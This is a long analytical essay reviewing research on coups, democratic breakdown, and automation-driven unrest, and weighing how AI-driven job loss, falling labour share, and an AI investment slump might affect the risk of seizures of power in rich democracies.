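*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poor countries were much more likely to have coups. According to The Globalist, the classic study of the "coup trap" found that each doubling of income per person cut the risk of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. After three doublings, a country would be eight times as rich and its risk would be about 3 to 22 percent of the original.

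Londregan and Poole found that one coup makes further coups more likely, a pattern they call the coup trap. The effect remained after they allowed for the possibility that poverty explains both. Niger is a recent example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president in 2023 and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. The war against the insurgents had helped bring Tchiani to power, but it later turned part of his own army against him. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, describes what happened in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The insurgents grew stronger, soldiers at one garrison detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate with them, and in August 2026 troops who had been fighting at the front tried to seize the capital.

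Later researchers doubted that poverty itself was the cause. By 2016 they had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and almost any of them could look important in a statistical model that included the right other variables. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tried to address this by testing 66 proposed causes on monthly data from 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions, testing each cause alongside every possible combination of up to three others. A cause passed if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects fell on one side of zero.

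Most of the proposed causes of coups failed the test. Slow economic growth, earlier coups, government crises, purges, general strikes and repression passed. Income per person, democracy and every characteristic of the armed forces failed, including the measures rulers take to guard against coups. Gassebner and colleagues stress that a cause that fails such a severe test may still matter, and that their results show only correlation.

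On average, when growth was ten percentage points lower in one year, the monthly risk of a coup was 0.15 percentage points higher in the next. A government crisis was associated with an increase of 0.57 points. An average country had one coup attempt every 19 years, which is a risk of a little over 0.4 percent a month. So a catastrophic slump raised the risk by about a third, while a government crisis more than doubled it. The result for government crises is less impressive than it sounds, however, because the term refers to situations that already threaten to bring the government down.

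*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, by Alexander Galetovic and Ricardo Sanhueza, similarly found that the level of income had little effect on coup attempts in autocracies, but that a recession in the previous year raised the probability of an attempt by 47 percent on average. By contrast, a student project at the London School of Economics, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and found that growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. The best predictor by a wide margin was how much influence the armed forces already had in government. The students think economic decline matters mainly when it weakens the state, for instance when a government can no longer pay its soldiers.

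These results fit the argument about AI less well than they first seem to. A slump raises the risk of a coup, but many economists expect advanced AI to speed up growth. If output soared while wages fell, the growth figures that Gassebner and colleagues used would indicate a lower risk of a coup. Their data contain hardly any cases of this combination, so they can't show whether coup risk depends on total output or on how ordinary workers fare. The finding about the state's ability to pay and command its forces probably carries over best, though AI could either strengthen or weaken that ability.

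### Which political systems break down

Jack Goldstone and seven colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, studied a wider set of failures, including civil wars and sharp moves away from democracy, in all countries with more than half a million people between 1955 and 2003. They compared each country where instability began with several in the same region that stayed stable that year, looking for conditions two years earlier that distinguished the two groups.

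Four measures were enough to sort the countries with over 80 percent accuracy: the type of political system, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state discrimination against minorities. The type of system mattered most. Full democracies and full autocracies were both fairly stable. What Goldstone and colleagues call partial democracies with factionalism had odds of instability about thirty times higher than full autocracies. These countries hold competitive elections, but rival blocs treat politics as a winner-take-all fight.

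An accuracy of 80 percent is less useful for prediction than it sounds, because breakdowns are rare. If three countries out of 150 were about to break down, a model that was right about 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the rest would probably identify two or three of the three, but it would also raise about 29 false alarms. The main predictor's power to predict violence may also be partly circular, because James Vreeland (2008) showed that the scale behind it partly used political violence to decide which countries were factional. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that a shock such as a recession has the same effect in a country with settled rules as in one with warring factions.

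### From crisis to emergency rule

Rich democracies have had many economic crises and few seizures of power, so researchers who study these countries usually look at milder outcomes. *Going to Extremes* (Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the far-right vote rose on average by about 30 percent of its previous level, which would take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13. Parliaments split into more parties, government majorities shrank, and people protested in the streets more often.

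They did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks unrelated to banks. They suggest that voters are more inclined to blame a financial crisis on the people in charge and to resent the bailouts that follow. The political effects of job losses from AI may therefore depend a good deal on whether voters see the losses as bad luck or as something a few rich companies did to them. Most of the political effects of financial crises faded within a decade. This supports the case for resilience, but a decade is a long time if AI systems are changing every few months.

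In most of these countries, extreme parties made gains and nothing worse followed. Such gains can become dangerous when parliament cannot produce a majority, as in Germany before 1933, because a government that cannot pass laws has a reason to rule by emergency decree. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) tracked 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force.

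It is hard to tell how much of this the emergencies caused. A leader who wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency in order to do it, and a war may produce both an emergency and a crackdown on the opposition. Many emergencies are also responses to floods or earthquakes and end without harm. But a leader who uses an emergency as a pretext is still the case to worry about if disorder creates openings, because that leader needed a crisis the public would accept as a reason.

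### Why confusion can matter more than numbers

Gassebner and colleagues write the decision to launch a coup as a simple sum. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the plotters' payoff if they succeed, and *C* their payoff if they fail, which may be prison or death. A rational plotter acts when

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is better than leaving things as they are. Disorder could change any of the three, but most of the causes that researchers have proposed work through *p*.

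Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the best-known account of what *p* depends on. Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants in Ghana's many coups at length. He argues that most soldiers badly want to avoid shooting at one another and don't want to be on the losing side, so each tries to work out what the others will do, knowing that the others are doing the same. He rejects the views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election inside the army, which the more popular side wins.

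This makes expectations self-fulfilling. Nobody resists a coup that everybody thinks will succeed, and nobody joins one that everybody thinks will fail. A coup by the same army, with the same weapons and grievances, could therefore succeed or fail depending on what people expect.

Coup plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the broadcasting station, announce that the whole army is behind them, and hide any resistance. The announcement is usually false when they make it, but it can become true within hours if no one contradicts it. In April 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant, Samuel Arthur, drove to the capital with about 120 men, captured the radio station and came close to overthrowing a government whose army was many times that size.

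Rank matters because it affects who can shape expectations. A general can summon other commanders to a meeting and make the coup look settled before it starts, whereas a sergeant has to create a conspicuous disturbance and hope others believe the coup will succeed. Singh found that about two thirds of attempts by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with around two in five by middle-ranking officers and under a third by the lowest ranks. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) identifies the leaders of coups from 1950 to 2020. Senior officers were the largest group, although middle and lower ranks led many too. Generals control more troops, so their higher success rate would also fit the view that coups are battles won by the stronger side. Singh's argument relies more on attempts in which the side with more force lost.

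The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, which lasted three days, is one of these. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, so they commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. But they looked nervous on television and failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. The public saw pictures of him standing on a tank and denouncing them, and commanders began to doubt that others would obey the plotters.

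Events in Madagascar in October 2025 also look like a case of coordination. *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Development Programme, describes how protests over water and power cuts spread across the country. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, a unit responsible for personnel and administration, sided with the demonstrators. The president fled, and within three days the unit announced that it controlled the armed forces. Such a unit is poorly suited to winning a battle, but every other soldier could see from its defection that the government might be finished.

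Two months later soldiers in Benin seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had dissolved the country's institutions. The government was back in full control the next day. A broadcast works only if listeners have some reason to believe it, and UNDP's account suggests that Madagascar's government had already lost the public's trust, which made its collapse easy to imagine.

Singh argues that disorder is dangerous even when it gives plotters no extra weapons, because it leaves soldiers unsure what others are doing, and a single visible event can then decide whether a coup succeeds. The Council on Foreign Relations advises US officials to treat information as a battlefield during a coup, partly because AI makes false stories easier to produce and spread. A forged order from a commander or a fake video of a president resigning would need to be believed for only a few hours to affect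 the outcome.

Easily made forgeries might also lead soldiers to distrust every broadcast, including genuine announcements by plotters. They would then probably follow their usual commanders. That would help a president who already gives the orders and hurt a lieutenant who has taken over a radio station, so AI-driven confusion may favour self-coups over mutinies.

### The durability of rich democracies

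Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found the strongest evidence against the argument in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997). They measured how long democracies survived at different income levels in 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 a year had an expected lifespan of about eight years. Between $4,000 and $6,000, the expected lifespan was a century. No democracy fell with an income above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its army took power. These figures are in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices, and $6,055 would be roughly $18,000 in 2026.

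Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income level, and none collapsed. Of 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell. The rich democracies survived oil shocks, high unemployment, terrorism and, in some cases, lost colonial wars during those years.

The absence of any collapse in 736 years does not show that the risk was zero. If the true risk had been 0.4 percent a year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. Conditions in the period were also unusually favorable for rich democracies, most of which were American allies with fast-growing economies.

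Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, found that the democracies that collapsed between the world wars were overwhelmingly new ones. Democracies with longer experience, such as Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, survived the Great Depression. Since the older democracies were mostly richer too, it is hard to separate the effect of wealth from that of experience.

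In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and the link between income and democracy disappeared. They think that events centuries ago set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. If they are right, wealth is largely a sign of strong institutions and provides little protection by itself. A rich country whose institutions had decayed could then be in more danger than we would expect from its income.

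The income threshold has also become less reliable since 1990. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country's income level was about that of Argentina in 1975. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, though its income was well above the threshold. Hungary's change was gradual and did not require military force. Whether it counts as an exception depends on the definition of democracy. Przeworski and Limongi asked whether an opposition could win an election and take office, and Hungary's opposition was still free to compete, though on badly unequal terms.

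The LSE students' model gave no warning of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 or the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The students concluded that a model built on conditions such as military influence can't detect a crisis that comes from political rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms.

South Korea is a more direct test. On the night of 3 December 2024 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The country was several times richer than Przeworski and Limongi's threshold and was not in an economic crisis. Within about three hours, 190 members entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to stop them. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Wealth did not prevent the attempt, but legislators, soldiers and judges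 defeated it, each expecting the others to act too.

All of this evidence comes from economies in which most income depends on people's work. Whether wealth would still protect democracy if that changed depends on why it does so now. Przeworski's explanation is that people with comfortable lives have little to gain from a fight over who rules and a lot to lose. That would also be true in an economy run largely by AI, as long as most people stayed comfortable, whether their money came from wages or the state.

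Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that a rich elite concedes democracy because the poor can threaten unrest or revolution. Democracy then redistributes income, which gives the elite a reason to mount a coup, and a stronger one where inequality is greater. Automation could weaken the poor's leverage, because people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and it could give the owners of AI much more to protect from taxation. Both could happen even if average income were higher than ever.

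Oil states are the closest available test, because a government funded by oil needs few workers and collects little tax from the public. Several of them are very rich and have never been democracies. Przeworski and Limongi left a handful of the most oil-dependent countries out of their analysis, so their threshold comes from a sample without the economies most like an economy that needs few workers. Norway found oil in the 1960s and has remained a model democracy, but it had been one for generations, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958 and was for a time the richest country in South America, yet it slid into authoritarian rule under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. These cases suggest that the institutions a country has when the oil money arrives matter a great deal. Established democracies would start with an advantage, but no country has yet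 stopped needing its people's labour.

### How yearly risks add up

An invented example helps to show what a temporary rise in risk would amount to. Suppose that an established democracy has a 0.1 percent chance of a seizure of power in an ordinary year. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one is compatible with Przeworski and Limongi's record. If the yearly risk is *r* and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one seizure in *n* years is

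1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For small risks this is close to *r* times *n*. The table applies it to several imaginary transitions to advanced AI.

| Yearly risk | Length of the period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary) | 10 years | 1.0% |
| 1% (ten times ordinary) | 5 years | 4.9% |
| 0.5% (five times ordinary) | 10 years | 4.9% |
| 0.5% (five times ordinary) | 20 years | 9.5% |
| 0.2% (twice ordinary) | 20 years | 3.9% |

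Five very dangerous years carry about the same total risk as ten fairly dangerous ones. Comparing them over the same decade adds five ordinary years to the shorter transition, which brings its risk to 5.4 percent and makes the slower transition slightly safer. But if a transition at five times the ordinary risk lasts twenty years, its total risk is 9.5 percent, against about 6.3 percent for the shorter one followed by fifteen ordinary years. A slower transition is safer only if its pace lowers the yearly risk enough to make up for the extra years, for example by giving courts and legislatures time to repair what has gone wrong, though people who hope that AI will spread gradually often assume that slower means safer.

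Fivefold and tenfold rises are much larger than those researchers have measured for actual shocks. A recession raised the risk of a coup attempt in autocracies by about half. A state of emergency raised the risk of democratic decline by three quarters, and a government crisis was associated with a little over twice the usual coup risk. If similar multipliers applied to the invented democracy for ten years, its total risk would rise from 1 percent to between 1.5 and 2.3 percent. Several shocks at once would raise the risk further, but one can't simply multiply their effects, because recessions, emergencies and government crises often cause one another.

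The only much larger difference in these studies is the thirtyfold one that Goldstone and colleagues found between kinds of political system. To raise the risk tenfold in an established democracy, AI would probably have to turn the country's politics into a contest between factions that no longer expect to survive losing an election. A deep recession alone would probably not be enough.

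## Could automation and job loss destabilise a political order?

Mass job loss is the most obvious way AI might split an established democracy into hostile factions. Economists and political scientists have measured how earlier machines affected riots, wages and votes, so there is some evidence about how large the shock would have to be to do this.

### Huntington's theory of disorder

The political scientist Huntington (1968) argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* that economic development was part of the cause of political disorder in poor countries after the Second World War. In the two decades after the war, 17 of the 20 countries of Latin America had successful coups, and insurgencies spread through Asia and Africa. American officials in the 1950s had expected development to bring stability. Cities, schools and mass media gave people new ideas about how they could live and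 drew them into politics, but the parties, courts and legislatures that might have dealt with their demands took much longer to develop.

He expressed this as three ratios:

- **Social frustration** is social mobilisation divided by economic development. People become frustrated when their hopes grow faster than the economy's ability to satisfy them.
- **Political participation** is social frustration divided by opportunities for mobility. People who can't get ahead by moving or changing jobs turn to politics.
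- **Political instability** is political participation divided by institutionalisation, meaning how durable and widely accepted a country's political organisations are.

These ratios are useful mainly for showing how a change in one quantity can offset a change in another. For example, if twice as many people make demands on a government, disorder need not follow as long as its institutions can handle twice the demand. Nobody can calculate a risk from the ratios, because the quantities have no agreed units.

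Huntington cited a study of 62 countries that compared how many new wants people had acquired with how well they could satisfy them. Only two of the 36 countries with frustrated populations were highly stable, while six of the 26 with satisfied populations were highly unstable. Economic growth was a weaker predictor of instability. Among 34 countries with an income per person below $500 a year, growth had almost no correlation with deaths from political violence.

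Huntington's ratio of frustration to mobility applies to AI best, because AI could remove many of the junior office jobs through which educated people start their careers. Retraining won't help them much if the same systems can also do the jobs they retrain for. The slow pace of AI regulation also resembles Huntington's central problem, which is that institutions develop more slowly than the society around them.

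Huntington's ratio of mobilisation to development fits AI less well. People in rich countries can already read, vote and see how others live, so AI would bring few new groups into politics. It would be more likely to lower people's prospects than to raise their hopes. Huntington allowed for this too, noting that revolutions often came when a sharp downturn followed a long period of growth, as in France in 1788–89. With AI, though, there may be no such downturn.

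Huntington also observed, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, that growth itself can destabilise a country, and this may apply better. Growth can increase the number of people whose living standards are falling, and it creates newly rich people who want political power to match their wealth. The owners of AI companies are obvious candidates for the second group. A rich faction with its own political aims looks more like the divided elites in past seizures of power than a crowd of unemployed workers does.

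People who lose their jobs may also withdraw from politics. Their withdrawal would appear as stability in Huntington's ratios, but it could leave fewer people willing to defend a government against a coup.

In a foreword written in 2006, Francis Fukuyama called the problem Huntington described partly transitional, since coups and insurgencies became less common in much of the world after 1968. He also pointed out that Huntington had rated the Soviet Union as highly developed politically, alongside Britain and the United States. Soviet institutions looked strong almost until the end, but they collapsed because many people inside them had stopped believing in them. Their collapse is a reason not to assume that old institutions will cope with AI because they coped with earlier shocks.

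### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing, or beating grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Horse-powered threshing machines raised each worker's output about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Starting in August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen burned farm property, smashed machines and attacked local authorities in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. These became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name appeared on the rioters' threatening letters.

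Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had helped cause the riots. They located the machines from agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared these locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

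This comparison could mislead, for example if farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and less than half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when fewer farms had machines, soil type made no clear difference to unrest. This pattern is hard to explain unless the machines contributed to the riots.

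The size of the effect is much less certain. In a simple comparison, each recorded machine was associated with roughly 0.4 additional riots. The method based on soil gives an estimate of more than six additional riots per machine, even though the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth attribute part of this difference to missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had newspaper advertisements mentioning one, so each recorded machine may represent several others.

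The link between machines and riots was stronger where labourers had fewer other places to find work. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, as Huntington's ratio of frustration to mobility would predict. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept animals. The summer of 1830 was wet, the harvest was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that the question is why the forest was dry, since somebody will always throw a match.

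Nobody used the Swing riots to seize power. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19. The soldiers obeyed orders, the rioters mostly wanted work and better wages, and no rival leader was trying to use the unrest. The riots added to the pressure for political reform, and in 1832 Parliament extended the vote to more of the middle class.

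Unrest over automation today would probably distract a government and give it an excuse for emergency powers. Both would favour a power grab by someone already in office. The danger would be greater if soldiers sympathised with the protesters and began to doubt whose orders to follow, as happened in Madagascar in 2025. Other jobs or a reliable income for displaced workers could keep job loss from leading to unrest, and political concessions could calm unrest that had already begun.

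Caprettini and Voth think most of the recent automation caused less unrest than threshing machines did because it was gradual, affected small parts of the workforce, such as telephone operators, and created skilled jobs. Threshing machines took the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and farmers ran them using horses and the labour of women and boys. AI would be a close parallel only if it affected a similarly large group quickly and created little other work.

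### Slow wages without a revolution

Industrial Britain is also a longer test, because wages there lagged behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

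Allen explains both periods with a model of economic growth. New technology increased the demand for machinery and factories, which raised profits. On his figures, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to around half. Factory and machinery owners invested part of their profits in more machinery. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with productivity.

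Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in labour's share. If *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price level and *Y* real output, then

labour's share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

Labour's share therefore depends on how fast real wages grow compared with output per worker, where real wages are calculated using *p*, the price of what the country produces. Allen had used the prices of what workers bought, because good figures for output prices did not yet exist. The two sets of prices diverged widely in Britain because it produced huge amounts of cotton cloth for export, and cloth was getting cheaper. With newer price data, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and that higher profits came at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that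 economists must look elsewhere for a precedent for rapid automation cutting labour's share.

The prices that workers paid may matter more politically, because people notice what their wages will buy. Crafts agrees that progress on this measure was slow, with real earnings rising by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by 16 percent. Other historians are more optimistic, and the estimates he discusses for growth from 1780 to 1840 range from 12 percent to 46.5 percent.

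Britain had no revolution, even if the more pessimistic wage estimates are right. It had machine-breaking, mass meetings and, from the late 1830s, the Chartists, who collected millions of signatures on petitions to give working men the vote. Governments responded with both troops and reforms, and never lost control of the army. Stagnant wages alone therefore seem to be a weak cause of a seizure of power, even when they last for two generations. But Britain is only one case, and France had revolutions in 1830 and 1848.

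Modern voters could make a government pay attention without waiting decades. That should help prevent riots, but it also lets economic anger affect who governs much sooner.

### Robots and radical voting

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's vulnerability, they estimated which jobs that person would probably have had in the labour market before automation, given their characteristics, and combined this with how easy those jobs were to automate and how quickly the country was installing robots. They did not use people's current jobs because automation might already have changed them. For example, a welder who lost his job to a robot and became a taxi driver would seem to have little to fear from robots.

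People with greater exposure to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues allowed for other influences such as hostility to immigration. According to Bocconi University, where they worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone at the 25th. Average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5 percent. In places where exposure varied most, such as northern France in 2002, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy.

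An effect of this size can matter in parliament. If a party grows from 5 to 8 percent of the vote, the other parties may find it harder to form a majority, as they do after financial crises. Some members of a divided elite might then look for an ally among the radicals, as Papen did. But people who vote for a radical party are also taking part in an established institution. The party can lose the next election, or join a government and obey the law. Mainstream parties can interrupt this route to a seizure of power by forming working coalitions and by compensating the people who lose from automation. Colantone is fairly hopeful about compensation, because firms that install robots tend to be successful and produce wealth that governments could tax. Competition from imports, by contrast, has ruined whole industrial districts.

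Experimental evidence is less alarming. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three studies in which she told people about the threat of automation and then asked for their political views. Her main finding, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), was that the information neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. People kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than either did, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

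In another experiment, reported in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), workers who feared automation did want higher taxes and more redistribution. They were also more inclined to join a union than to learn new skills or change occupation. Neither response is radical, and democracies dealt with similar demands in the twentieth century, though such demands put pressure on public budgets.

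Zhang's results do not necessarily contradict those of Anelli and colleagues, because reading about automation for a few minutes is very different from spending ten years in a town where the factory no longer hires. People may also blame something else for the effects of automation. *Misattributed blame* argues that workers' anger about globalisation often has economic causes, but that workers misidentify those causes and so demand policies that do little to help them. If that is right, AI could make politics angrier without becoming a major political issue itself. A politician who blamed immigrants for the missing jobs would gain support, but removing immigrants would not bring the jobs back, so the anger could continue.

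### Graduates who can't get started

Industrial robots mostly threatened workers without degrees. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* points out that research on how automation affects voting has therefore concentrated on them. Earlier researchers generally saw graduates as winners from new technology and found that they supported mainstream parties. Generative AI may change this because it can do much of what a junior programmer or analyst does.

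Huntington thought educated people were more politically dangerous than uneducated ones, because they had higher aspirations and made more demands on the government. Tunisia is a later example. In 2010 its unemployment rate was nearly a quarter among graduates and about 13 percent overall. Protests spread from a poor inland town to the capital that winter, the army would not save President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, and he fled. Graduates were only part of the movement, and decades of dictatorship and corruption had given almost everyone a grievance.

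The best data on young workers and AI come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help to do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

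Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do a task for them, while employment was steady or rising in those where people used it to help them do the task themselves.

Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study, which put the relative decline at 16 percent, and consider its attribution to AI flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller difference than their payroll data. But the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked,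 so high borrowing costs are a less convincing explanation.

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring for office jobs fell by 28 percent. Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence in 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young Canadians were also having more trouble getting jobs that AI hardly affects.

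A generation of frustrated graduates could weaken a government's legitimacy and give its opponents capable organisers. It could also divide the elite, since many of these graduates have influential parents who expected them to do well. But slow hiring spreads the harm across people who never meet, such as the applicants who miss out when a firm hires 20 trainees instead of 40. A factory closure, by contrast, gives a thousand people the same grievance on the same day. Many of the graduates will take other jobs, stay in education or move home. A government could interrupt this process fairly cheaply with public hiring and subsidised first jobs while the people affected are still a small part of the workforce.

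### When taxes depend on wages

A government can survive a lot of discontent if it can pay its soldiers, police and pensioners. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, which governments often tax more lightly, revenue may fall just as more people need help.

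How much tax revenue a government would lose to automation depends on growth. Suppose that labour receives 60 percent of national income and pays 30 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive the rest and pay 15 percent. The government collects 24 percent of national income. If labour's share falls to 50 percent, the government collects 22.5 percent, and the economy would have to be about 7 percent larger to make up the loss. If labour's share falls to 30 percent, the government collects 19.5 percent, and the economy would have to be 23 percent larger. Rapid growth from AI could make up even that loss, although the government would also be spending more on unemployment.

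Labour's share of national income has fallen in many rich countries in recent decades, and Crafts notes that several economists attribute a substantial part of the fall to technology. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US national income. International Business Times reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60 percent that economists often quote. It has fallen gradually since about 1970, long before generative AI.

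A government running short of money could create the best opportunity for a coup, because unpaid troops have weapons, a grievance and a reason to listen to anyone who promises to pay them. But tax revenue falls more slowly than a riot or a bank run develops, and a rich country can borrow for years while its legislature raises taxes on profits. The danger would be greater if AI companies became influential enough to block those taxes, or moved their profits abroad. Smaller countries that use AI but don't own it could have the problem sooner, because the profits would be taxable in another country.

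### If the AI boom ends in a slump

AI could also disrupt the economy by disappointing investors. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, warned in March that a sharp correction in AI investment would have a major effect on the US economy. It added that the International Monetary Fund, comparing share prices with company profits, saw less risk of a bubble than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

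Part of that correction may have come in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent in what The Next Web called the biggest AI sell-off in months. That left the index about 12 percent below its October record. Chip companies lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, and another sell-off followed on 4 December. But the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had doubled its revenue in a year.

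Large falls in technology shares have left political institutions intact. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the United States had only a mild recession. The 2008 financial crisis did far more damage because the losses spread through banks. A fall in AI shares would therefore be more dangerous if lenders had financed many of the data centres and could not get their money back. Voters would then probably see governments rescue the companies that had threatened their jobs.

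A banking crisis would distract the government, weaken its legitimacy and make emergency measures seem normal. Central banks and deposit insurance can interrupt the panic, and unemployment benefits can limit the harm to households. A slump would reduce the money available for developing new AI, so the people most able to exploit a crisis might have fewer resources for doing so. But existing models would keep running, and firms under pressure to cut costs might adopt them faster. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), found that most losses of routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s occurred in or around recessions. AI-driven job losses could also be concentrated in recessions, with several years of losses occurring within a few months.

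### How close are present effects to the historical ones?

The job losses that economists could measure by late 2026 look more like those from industrial robots than those from threshing machines. They affect particular groups, arrive gradually and mostly take the form of fewer openings. Threshing machines took away a main source of winter income from labourers who had few alternatives. Yet winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6 percent against 5.5 percent. A serious loss of income can barely show in the unemployment rate, so the 2026 figures are only partly reassuring.

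DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says that studies cannot yet determine the total effect of AI on jobs, partly because firms have adopted it only modestly. Some industries may already show something close to what people fear for the whole economy, which is falling employment alongside rising output. INSEE reports that employment in the most exposed sectors seems to have fallen over the past two years, most clearly in computer programming, while the value that programming firms produce has risen in both France and the United States.

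The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), estimates that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These workers can still find other jobs, but their options are worse than before. The decline is not happening everywhere, as an industry association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

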